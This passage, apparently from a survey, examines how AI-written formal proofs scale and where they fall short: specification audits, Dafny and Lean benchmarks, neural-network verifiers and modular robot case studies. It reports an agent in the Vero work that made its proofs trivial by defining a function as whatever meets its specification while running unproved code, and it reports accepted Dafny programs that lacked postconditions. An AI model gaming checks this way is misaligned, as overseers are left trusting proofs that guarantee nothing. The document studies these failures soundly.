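The time needed to check a finished proof is much more predictable than the time needed to find one, but it can still be long for a large proof. Checking speed varies enormously with the kind of step. At an assumed 100 lines per second, a proof assistant would check the 165,000 hand-written lines of the seL4 proof in under half an hour, the xv6 development in about four and a half hours, and 180 million lines in about three weeks on one processor. Separate files can often be checked at the same time,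 so many processors can share the work. The seL4 team checks its proofs after every change to the kernel. A project whose proofs took three weeks to check on one processor would need a lot of hardware to do the same.

AI-written proofs also tend to be longer than necessary. Kan and colleagues describe a case where an expert handled all the routine goals with one command, while Claude's first version handled them one by one. They added a second agent that shortens accepted proofs, and the proof assistant checks each new version. This takes more model time at first but should make the proof easier to maintain.

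### A lower price or slower growth?

Suppose the cost of a proof is

$$C = a \times s^k$$

where *s* is the length of the specification, *a* sets the price of a small proof and *k* determines how fast the cost grows. Growth is linear if *k* = 1 and quadratic if *k* = 2. A cheaper way of writing proofs lowers *a*. It may leave *k* where it was.

How much a saving helps depends on how fast cost grows. With the factor of 20 from the comparison of xv6 with seL4, the same budget covers a specification 20 times as long if cost grows linearly, but only about 4.5 times as long if cost grows with the square of the length. If each new yes-or-no percept doubles the cost, as in the worst case for model checking, the same budget covers four more percepts. The saving would also cut the quadratic estimate for a specification ten times as long as seL4's from 1,100 person-years to 55, which is possible for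 a large company but still far from routine.

None of these studies measures *k*. Measuring it would require giving the same agent increasingly large versions of one system, letting it finish each proof, and recording the tokens, checking time and human labour. Dennis and colleagues did something similar for model checking by enlarging the grid their robot searched and keeping everything else the same.

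Aria comes closest to measuring the effort verification takes. The average lemma took 321 seconds in the collection of 4,257 and 706 seconds in the collection of 217, so lemmas did not take longer to prove in the larger collection. This does not show that total effort grows linearly. The quadratic pattern in Matichuk and colleagues' data concerns how much proof a statement needs in total, including all the lemmas beneath it, whereas Aria received those lemmas as separate tasks with their statements already written. If a system twice as large needs four times as many lemmas, total proving time grows quadratically even if each lemma takes five minutes.

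Kan and colleagues recommend splitting proofs into smaller lemmas. One part of Iris has 72 lemmas in its Lean version and 49 in its Rocq version. Aria needed 97 seconds per lemma in Lean and 149 in Rocq, so the total time was about the same, at 1.9 hours for Lean and 2.0 for Rocq. Aria was more likely to prove the smaller lemmas at the first attempt. This is only one comparison, and it mixes the effect of splitting with the change of language.

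Vero's results suggest steeper growth, since success falls as the chains of lemmas get longer, and larger systems probably need longer chains. But a success rate within 90 minutes doesn't measure how much work the hard cases take, because an agent might finish them in three hours or might never finish them.

Reusing earlier work could slow the growth in verification costs more than writing proofs faster does. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anyone verifying Matichuk's short program that searches for a counterexample can now cite that proof. Likewise, the next project on RISC-V can start from Kaashoek and Zeldovich's framework instead of building its own.

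None of these trials involved a rational agent. Making proofs easier to write does not make AJPF generate states faster, but it could make some of that search unnecessary. If coding agents became good at noticing shortcuts, like the single instruction that halts the robot with 40 percepts, percepts irrelevant to a requirement would add almost no work to its verification. There may be no such shortcut for an agent whose decision depends on all 40 percepts together.

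## Audits of specifications: what a checked proof can leave out

When AI writes the proof, people still have to decide what it should prove. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, Heiser shows how easily a specification can be too weak, using a function that sorts a list of integers and adding one condition at a time. The table shows his conditions applied to the input [1, 0, 1]. The last column gives what one would have to prove about insertion sort, which puts each number in turn into its place in an already sorted list.

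| Condition added | Wrong output still allowed | Outputs allowed | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of integers, as long as the input | [7, 7, 2] | Infinitely many | Each insertion makes the list one longer |
| Ascending order | [0, 1, 2] | Infinitely many | Inserting into a sorted list leaves it sorted |
| Every number in the output occurs in the input | [0, 0, 1] | Four | Each insertion adds only the new number |
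| Every number occurs equally often in both lists | None | One | Each insertion raises the new number's count by one and changes no other count |

A function that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to the right length, meets the first two conditions. The third condition rules it out but still does not treat duplicates correctly. The code is the same in every row, while the theorem gets stronger and the proof gets longer. Heiser expects the last condition to take much more work than the others, though he gives no measurements.

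The last condition makes two of the others unnecessary, because lists that contain the same numbers equally often also have the same length. Ascending order and equal counts are therefore a complete specification, and a stronger one than the first three rows together. A specification's length is only a rough guide to how much it requires. Heiser, who has worked on verified kernels for two decades, was sure he would get the last condition wrong if he wrote it formally, so he did not try.

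### What a 99% verification rate counts

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) audited programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for Dafny to verify. They reproduced a 2025 method by Li and colleagues, in which the model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python once it is verified. The model made ten attempts at each of 1,447 short programming tasks from three benchmarks.

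In Dafny, a requirement on a method's result is called a postcondition. For a method that finds the largest number in a list, it could say that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger. The audit counted how many accepted programs had a postcondition at all, and how many had one that used a definition from the separate specification file:

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
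|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Dafny accepted the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Of those, any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Of those accepted, postcondition uses the specification file | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The 99.1% is therefore the share of HumanEval attempts that Dafny accepted. Almost 95% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny checked properties such as termination, but not whether the programs returned the right answer. Only 1,270 of the 1,640 attempts passed the benchmark's extended tests, so at least 355 accepted programs failed them.

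Vempaty and colleagues blame the metric rather than Li's method. The model copied the pattern of the example in Li's prompt, which has test cases but no postcondition. Dafny assumes the test cases are true during verification and checks them when the program runs.

The 1.9% also counts definitions in the specification file that are always true and omits useful postconditions written directly in the program, such as "the result is twice *x*", so it should not be read as the share of programs with a meaningful specification. The share without any postcondition, 94.7%, is more informative, because Dafny proved nothing about which answer those programs return.

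Vempaty and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure: the verifier rejects the program, the proof has no link to the specification, or the specification does not express what people wanted. If the specification for finding the largest number requires only that the result is not negative, a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes both the verifier and the check that the proof is linked to the specification.

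The researchers used their own system, VCG, to measure how often specifications fail in this way. VCG rejects any component whose postcondition does not refer to the specification. On one set of Rust tasks, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On another set, from the VeriContest benchmark, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests rather than from the specifications.

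They then examined the specifications of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that had passed the hidden tests. They turned each postcondition into a small program and checked that it accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. They also compared each specification's assumptions about the input with the correct ones. Only 535 specifications (41%) passed both checks, so about a third of the fully verified programs passed these checks as well as the hidden tests.

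### Proving that a specification is wrong

Ye and colleagues used AI agents to look for mistakes in the specifications of their Vero benchmark. Each Vero specification is a statement about an arbitrary implementation, so an agent can try to prove in Lean that no implementation satisfies it. Agents could also prove that the reference code violates its specifications, or that several specifications conflict even though a program could satisfy each one alone. Lean checked each proof, and the researchers then compared the disputed specification with the original source.

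This procedure exposed 38 faulty specifications in nine of the 43 repositories, and the researchers repaired them before scoring any agents. Eighteen contained a mistranslated definition, 16 of them in a single data-compression library. Another 17 lacked a necessary condition, two did not match the reference code, and one contradicted another specification.

The contradiction, which human reviewers had missed, concerned Base64, a way of writing data as text that uses "=" as padding. One specification required the program to recognise "=" as padding, while the other required it to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the standard character table, a range that includes "=".

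Repairs to specifications can also be wrong. Four specifications that compared the number of ones in long strings of bits were false when the count was too large for a 64-bit word. The researchers' first correction was also false for very long strings, and a second agent rejected it.

Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 faults and OpenAI's Codex found 30, with 25 in common. If the two had searched independently, this overlap would suggest that they missed only about two faults. But similar agents probably have trouble finding the same faults, and several of the 38 have a common cause, so they may have missed more.

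The audit can detect specifications that demand too much, but not ones that demand too little. Heiser's first three conditions would pass it, since they don't conflict and every correct sorting program satisfies them. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this limit and rely on human review for what the audit misses.

Examples can expose a weak specification. Swamy and Lahiri (2026), in *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, found and automatically repaired gaps in AutoCLRS, a collection of textbook algorithms that AI agents had formalised. For sorting, such a test could be to prove, from the specification alone, that the result for [1, 0, 1] is [0, 1, 1]. This can't be proved from only the first three conditions, because they also allow [0, 0, 1].

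An auditor can also test a specification on a system with known faults. Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify parts of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp. According to a news report quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), the agents also examined old versions with security flaws that had long since been fixed, identified the flaws, and showed that those versions could not be verified. This is good evidence that the specification excludes those flaws, but the test cannot reveal a requirement that nobody has thought of.

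### What else a proof relies on

Besides the specification, the trusted base includes the model of the programming language or processor, the assumptions about the environment, and the proof checker. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Signal proofs have about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor semantics. Someone should read the trusted lines, though not the proofs themselves. At an assumed 100 lines an hour, that would take one person about six and a half weeks. The proofs also cover only a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

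If an AI system writes the formal model of a program, the model may describe a different program. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm etcd uses. It passed every check but had little in common with etcd's code. Across leading AI systems, such formal models scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real code.

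Verifying the compiled program avoids part of this problem. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that one processor model also covers programs from many languages. Keles considers the remaining trusted base "still huge", because it includes the behaviour of both the processor and Linux. Models of that behaviour can contain mistakes, such as the one the xv6 proof exposed in the official description of RISC-V.

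A false assumption can make a proof worthless without any mistake in the reasoning. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of an AI system that had to formalise the incorrect claim "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). The system declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. An agent's proof has the same weakness if it assumes a combination of percepts that can never occur.

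The proof may also be about different code from the code that runs. While developing Vero, Ye and colleagues asked an agent for a function that finds the length of the shortest route through a network. The agent defined the function as whatever length satisfies the specification, which made the proofs trivial, and attached a real algorithm for the computer to run instead. The algorithm agreed with the reference code on all 20,440 test networks, but nobody had proved anything about it. The team's grader now rejects this trick.

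Errors also turn up in the software around the proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that testing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, with generated inputs uncovered a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. Symbolic Software (2026) reports three bugs in libcrux, a verified cryptographic library: two in the mathematical specification and one in a correctness proof that the documentation lists as complete. Symbolic Software is in a public dispute with libcrux's developers, so its account is not neutral, but others can check the bugs against the published code.

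### Specification and review as a cost

Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, argue that specification has become the bottleneck, and the seL4 figures show how this could happen. Specifications took about half a person-year, or 2%, of the 20.5 person-years spent on specifications, tools and proofs. If AI cut the other 20 person-years to one and the specifications still took half a person-year, they would make up a third of the work, or more if the Haskell prototype counts as specification work.

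In Vero, which is more recent, people took between several hours and a few days to prepare each repository, and they spent much of that time reviewing definitions and specifications. The best agent then attempted the code and proofs for about $67 per repository, far less than the cost of a few days of an expert's time.

The work of reviewing specifications also grows with the system. In seL4, specification length grew roughly in proportion to the code, so a system twice as large would have about twice as much specification to read. The number of possible conflicts can grow faster, because any two specifications might contradict each other. The average Vero repository has 63 specifications, which form 1,953 pairs, and doubling the specifications would roughly quadruple the pairs. Agents can search for contradictions, but when they find one, somebody has to decide which specification is right.

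The case is weaker when a short requirement covers a lot of code. Isolation, the requirement that one program cannot read or change another's data, is one example, and the no-crash requirement for the 123 libraries in Anthropic's project is another. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, software converted the existing tests into specifications. People may also have settled the specification already. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic only had to confirm that the statement Claude proved matched the one in Lean's standard mathematics library, however long the proof was.

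General requirements miss mistakes that are specific to one program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about software that breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, such as a shop that applies the same discount twice. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. A proof that the shop never crashes, or that customers cannot read each other's orders, would not reveal the discount error.

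Specification and review therefore limit verification mainly when the requirements are specific to the system. For memory safety and isolation, most of the work is still writing the proof and modeling the machine.

### Agents whose purpose is hard to state

Some requirements on an agent stay short as the agent grows. An engineer can require that the agent never gives a command outside a permitted list, or that two robots never enter the same location. A larger agent may take longer to check against these requirements, but the requirements themselves contain no more to review.

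A requirement to do the job well is much harder to write. The search-and-rescue robot would satisfy its rule about leaving an area if it stood still forever and never believed it could leave. A further requirement that it eventually leave would rule out this behavior, but would still allow the robot to declare every area empty without searching. Each such addition resembles one of Heiser's added conditions for sorting, but it may be impossible to complete the list of conditions for rescuing people, as one can for sorting.

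Keles compares the parts of software closest to its users to a car seat, which has design guidelines and preferences but, unlike the engine, no formula. He thinks one can still prove some properties of such software, but not that it is correct as a whole. Much of what people want from a home-care robot also has no formula. For example, what "Do not upset the resident" requires depends on the resident, the occasion and what the robot would have to leave undone to comply.

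Fisher's small agent helps with the search, but making a program smaller does not make its purpose easier to state. If the agent has 20 yes-or-no percepts and no short rule gives the right action, a complete specification may have to list the right action for each of about a million combinations. Whoever writes that list could make the same mistakes in it as in the program, and a proof would show only that the two agree.

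## Benchmarks: verifying neural networks

Engineers often train a neural network on examples when nobody can list the right action for every combination of inputs. The network's decisions come from its weights, the numbers that multiply the values passing from one unit to the next. A requirement has to specify which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, because the network has no plans to read and no stored beliefs that a formula could refer to.

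A typical requirement is that the output stays within bounds for every input in a region *X*:

$$\forall x \in X:\quad l \le f(x) \le u$$

Here *f* is the function the network computes, and *l* and *u* are the limits. For an image classifier, the usual requirement is local robustness, which means the label must stay the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount *ε*.

### How the cases double

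Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we know which units have positive sums, the network is a linear function, and we can quickly find its largest and smallest outputs with standard methods. But a unit whose sum could have either sign leaves two cases to consider, so *n* such units give up to $2^n$ linear cases.

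Take a network with one input *x* between −1 and 1. Its first unit computes ReLU(*x*), its second computes ReLU(−*x*), and the output *y* is their sum. We want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. A unit is "on" below if it passes on its sum and "off" if it outputs zero:

| First unit | Second unit | Possible *x* | Output *y* | Largest *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | *x* | 1 |
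| Off | On | −1 to 0 | −*x* | 1 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output never exceeds 1, so the requirement holds. With 300 undecided units, the same table would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows.

### How verifiers avoid most of the cases

Bound propagation calculates a range for each unit, layer by layer. In the example, each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so *y* must be between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove that *y* stays below 1.5. The calculation allows both units to reach 1 at once, which is impossible because they depend on the same *x*.

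Branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. If *x* is at least 0, the second unit outputs zero, and if *x* is at most 0, the first unit does. In both cases *y* is at most 1. This single split decides both units, so it leaves two cases instead of four.

A better kind of bound needs no split. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is never above the line (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) is never above (1 − *x*)/2. When we add the two lines, *x* cancels and leaves 1, so *y* is at most 1. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains how a method called CROWN carries such linear bounds through a whole network. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds. If they are still too loose, it splits the problem and calculates bounds for thousands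 of parts at once on a graphics processor. In the worst case, it must still check exponentially many parts.

Loose bounds get worse as a network gets deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the linear bounds with plain ranges. In a network with two layers of 256 units, this made almost no difference. With four layers, the final bounds changed by up to 5.6, and with six, by up to 792.

Memory is another limit. The weights of a single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 gigabytes, before the verifier stores any bounds. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the weights between two graphics processors, which cut peak memory on each by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds.

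### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that finding an input that breaks a requirement is NP-complete for ReLU networks. They showed that a network can encode any logic puzzle made of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit can handle this clause:

$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}\big(1 - (a + b + (1 - c))\big)$$

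The result is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. Adding the results for all the clauses gives the number of satisfied clauses. A verifier that could always determine whether this total can reach the number of clauses could therefore solve every such puzzle. The full proof adds units that keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. NP-complete problems are probably easier than the PSPACE-complete problem of checking a system of components, but the NP-completeness result covers only a single pass through the network, whereas an agent acts repeatedly.

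Earlier tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent while it searches for a solution. It tries to repair the inconsistency and splits the problem into cases for that unit only after five attempts.

They tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design used a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which 45 networks replaced with less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The results included these:

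| Requirement | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If it is directly ahead, never advise "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Each proved for 42 networks | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, never advise a strong turn | Timed out on the one network tested | – |
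| With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", advise only that or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample in the one network tested | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations. Another requirement failed on 35 networks, but people later judged the behaviour acceptable, so the mistake was in the specification.

For the first requirement in the table, Reluplex split about 37,000 times per network, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible cases. After it split on about a tenth of the units, the bounds often determined the states of all the others.

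The time also depended heavily on the size of the input region. For one network and one input, Katz and colleagues proved that small changes to the input would not alter the network's advice. The proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours, more than 2,400 times as long, for changes of up to 0.1.

### The 2026 competition

Verifiers have become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reports that three tools in the latest annual competition settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within the limit of 116 seconds each. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds per network to check the first requirement in the table above, while Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours. Part of the gain comes from better hardware.

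The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The other 6% include timeouts, errors and inconclusive runs, which the published totals do not separate. Almost a third of all the tasks concern two tiny sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved every one of these. Without them its share falls to 91%. Its results varied widely between types of network:

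| Networks | Parameters in each | Time limit per task | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
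| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

In all of these tasks except ACAS Xu, the verifier checks whether a label stays the same throughout a small region of inputs. The largest network had a perfect score, while the much smaller vision transformers had the lowest in the table. The number of parameters therefore predicts the cost of verification as poorly as an agent's number of rules does. Some of the VGG16 tasks change only a single pixel, which probably leaves few units undecided.

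The choice of tasks also affects the scores. The vision transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks exclude tasks that a simple method could already prove. In all 36 solved traffic-sign tasks, the tools found counterexamples, and no tool proved that any of these classifiers was robust.

Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. ReluSplitter, a program by Li and Nguyen, rewrites a network to have more undecided units without changing its outputs. On a set of tasks that included such rewritten networks, PyRAT solved 78% of the tasks and α,β-CROWN solved all of them.

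Most of the image tasks cover only images close to a given one, but a guarantee for an agent should usually cover every situation it may face. The closest match in the competition is a set of 12 controller tasks. In these, tools check whether a system that starts in a state marked as safe will stay in such states, considering every state within given limits. Three tools solved all 12, but the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and the systems have two to six state variables.

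Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, but that benchmark excluded most tasks with counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly declared everything robust might also score highly. The competition does not yet require tools to produce proofs that a separate program could check, so users must trust the whole verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal.

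AI has already reduced the work of writing such a verifier. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 tasks. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### What researchers have proved about transformers

Language models are transformers, networks that use attention to relate each word to the others. Attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and such a product is harder to bound than a ReLU unit. If *q* and *k* are both between −1 and 1, their product *qk* is never more than *q* − *k* + 1, but at *q* = 1 and *k* = −1 this bound gives 3, while the product is −1. A second bound, *k* − *q* + 1, is exact at that point but gives 3 at *q* = −1 and *k* = 1. Using the lower bound at each point would be more precise, but the number of combinations of bounds would grow exponentially as they passed through the network.

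In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) instead blend the two bounds into one and search for the best blend. They tested this on models that classify reviews as positive or negative, namely transformers with one to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. Each proof allowed changes to the numbers representing one word. In the six-layer models, the largest change they could prove harmless was up to 3.6 times as large as with an earlier method. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) also report tighter bounds, with larger gains in deeper models. Liu and colleagues still describe transformer verification as being "at a very early stage".

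Researchers have proved some facts about parts of larger models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives guaranteed bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and in the second layer of a larger version. The bounds hold for small changes around a few sample inputs and do not limit the whole model's output.

Another approach starts from an explanation of how a network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studies one-layer transformers trained to return the largest of several numbers. This task is small enough to prove a network's accuracy by running it on every input, which takes about 16.8 million runs for four numbers with 64 possible values each. A good explanation can shorten the proof. For example, if attention reliably picks out the largest number, a proof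 can treat many inputs together.

The accuracy a proof can guarantee is usually lower when the proof is shorter, because a shorter proof has to allow for the worst effect of everything the explanation leaves out. The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found was that many small errors with no apparent pattern add up. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour.

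*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) reverses the method by using the proofs to judge explanations, since a more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof. The paper also cites later work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) extracts the part of a transformer responsible for one task and uses a solver to check claims about it that cover a finite set of inputs and a limited choice of outputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes relating transformers to simpler machines whose abilities mathematicians already understand.

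The largest open language models have about a trillion parameters, around 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 and more than 13 million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. They also accept too many inputs to check one by one. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token prompts.

### Computation and the missing requirement

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters, which would overcome the computational obstacle for those properties. But it also notes that nobody has an adequate mathematical model of changes that preserve meaning. To prove that rephrasing a question does not change the answer, for example, a verifier needs a definition of which questions mean the same thing.

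Researchers work around this in the competition's sentence classifiers, one of which has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. For each such question, the researchers generated variations and used a language model to turn each variation into a list of 30 numbers. They took the smallest box containing all these lists and required the classifier to give the right label everywhere inside it. A new way of asking the question may fall outside the box, and many points inside it may match no sentence. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers.

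The ACAS Xu requirements were much easier to write because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A network that chooses among a few actions using such quantities may be small enough to verify and have requirements that people can state. For a language model acting as a general assistant, both the size of the network and the difficulty of stating requirements are obstacles, and a faster computer would help only with the size.

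### Networks trained to be verifiable, and weaker guarantees

Engineers can train a network so that its bounds stay tight. Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way for the competition and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. "Proved" below is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proved the label robust:

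| Images and allowed change per pixel | Network | Correct | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

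Only 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks timed out, but they used almost 35 days of computing time. Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts in the first pair and made no real difference in the second. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for the larger change were easier to verify but labelled far fewer images correctly. Training can therefore increase the range of networks that verifiers can handle, but it may make those networks less useful.

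A probabilistic guarantee can cover much larger models. If 3,000 inputs drawn independently at random cause no failure, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Larger models need the same number of runs, but each run takes more computation. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a billion would take about three billion runs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) develops a method for such rare failures, with guarantees of accuracy that earlier estimates lacked.

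These guarantees hold only for inputs drawn the same way as the samples, and an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Even a low failure rate may be too high for an agent that acts often. At 0.1%, an agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day would fail about ten times a day. Engineers may then prefer to leave the network unverified and verify a smaller component that limits what the network can do.

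## Case reports: systems built around a small verified part

If the cost of verification grows with the square of a specification's length, as the seL4 records suggest, dividing a system into modules saves effort even when people verify every module. Heiser gives the calculation in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*. Suppose a specification of length *S* costs *S*² to verify. Splitting it into *k* equal modules gives a total of

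$$k \times \left(\frac{S}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{S^2}{k}$$

Five modules therefore cost a fifth as much as the whole. Heiser calls this argument "vastly over-simplified". Each module also needs a description of how it interacts with the others, which makes the combined specification longer, and somebody has to prove that the modules together do what the whole system should. The table below starts from a specification of 10 units. From the third row on, each module has one extra unit for its interfaces:

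| What people verify | Length of each specification | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole system | 10 | 100 |
| Five modules, ignoring interfaces | 2 | 20 |
| Five modules | 3 | 45 |
| Ten modules | 2 | 40 |
| Twenty modules | 1.5 | 45 |
| Only one of the five modules | 3 | 9 |

In this example, verification takes the least work with ten modules. With more than ten, the extra interfaces add more work than the smaller modules save. The totals don't include the proof that the modules work together.

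The last row represents Fisher's proposal to verify the decision-maker and leave the rest to testing, mathematical analysis or stated assumptions. This would save effort even if effort grew linearly instead of quadratically. Verifying one module would then take 3 units, compared with 10 for the undivided system and 15 for all five modules. But four fifths of the system would have no proof, so the value of the result depends on what engineers can establish about those parts by other means.

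### Two robots and a radio link

The search-and-rescue robots show how a proof about decisions can support a conclusion about the world. Dennis and colleagues first used AJPF to check the searching robot alone. They proved that if it never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has been in every square of the grid. They then added three assumptions:

- The robot believes it sees a human exactly when the two are in the same square.
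- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it really is there.
- The human stays in one square.

If the robot never saw the human, it would visit every square, including the human's, where its sensors would detect the human. This is a contradiction, so the robot must find the human. An automatic theorem prover confirmed this for a 3 × 3 grid. The third assumption is easy to overlook, but without it the human could crawl into a square the robot has already searched.

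The result for both robots follows in a similar way. The searcher always sends a message when it believes it has found a human, and once the lifter receives such a message, it eventually believes the human is free. So if messages always arrive, then whenever the searcher believes it has found a human, the lifter eventually believes the human is free. Checking each robot separately also keeps the search smaller.

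This conclusion is still about what the lifter believes. In the first version of the program, the lifter believes the human is free once it has moved some rubble, and it may be wrong. In the second version, it keeps lifting until its sensors show that the area is clear. The resulting belief has a better basis but is harder to guarantee. For the second version, Dennis and colleagues could prove only that the lifter eventually either intends to free the human or believes it has done so. To prove the original conclusion, they had to assume that whenever the lifter intends to free the human, it eventually believes the rubble is clear.

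Engineers can test each assumption separately, but the chances of failure add up. If the sensors, the motors and the radio link each fail in 2% of missions, at least one may fail in up to 6%, and in those missions the proof guarantees nothing about the human.

### Cruise control and an existing proof

Sometimes a proof about the unverified part of the system already exists. Loos and colleagues had used KeYmaera, a prover for systems that combine programs with physical motion, to show that cars following a certain rule never collide. They started with two cars in one lane and worked up to any number of cars and lanes. Under the rule, a car may accelerate only if it is a safe distance behind the car in front. If it is too close and still moving, it must brake at a set rate or harder.

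The safe distance depends on speed, braking and reaction time. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The car behind may accelerate at 2 m/s² for one second before it reacts, covering 31 metres and reaching 32 m/s. If it then brakes at 5 m/s², it needs another 102 metres to stop. The car in front may brake at 10 m/s² and stop within 45 metres. The gap must therefore be more than about 88 metres.

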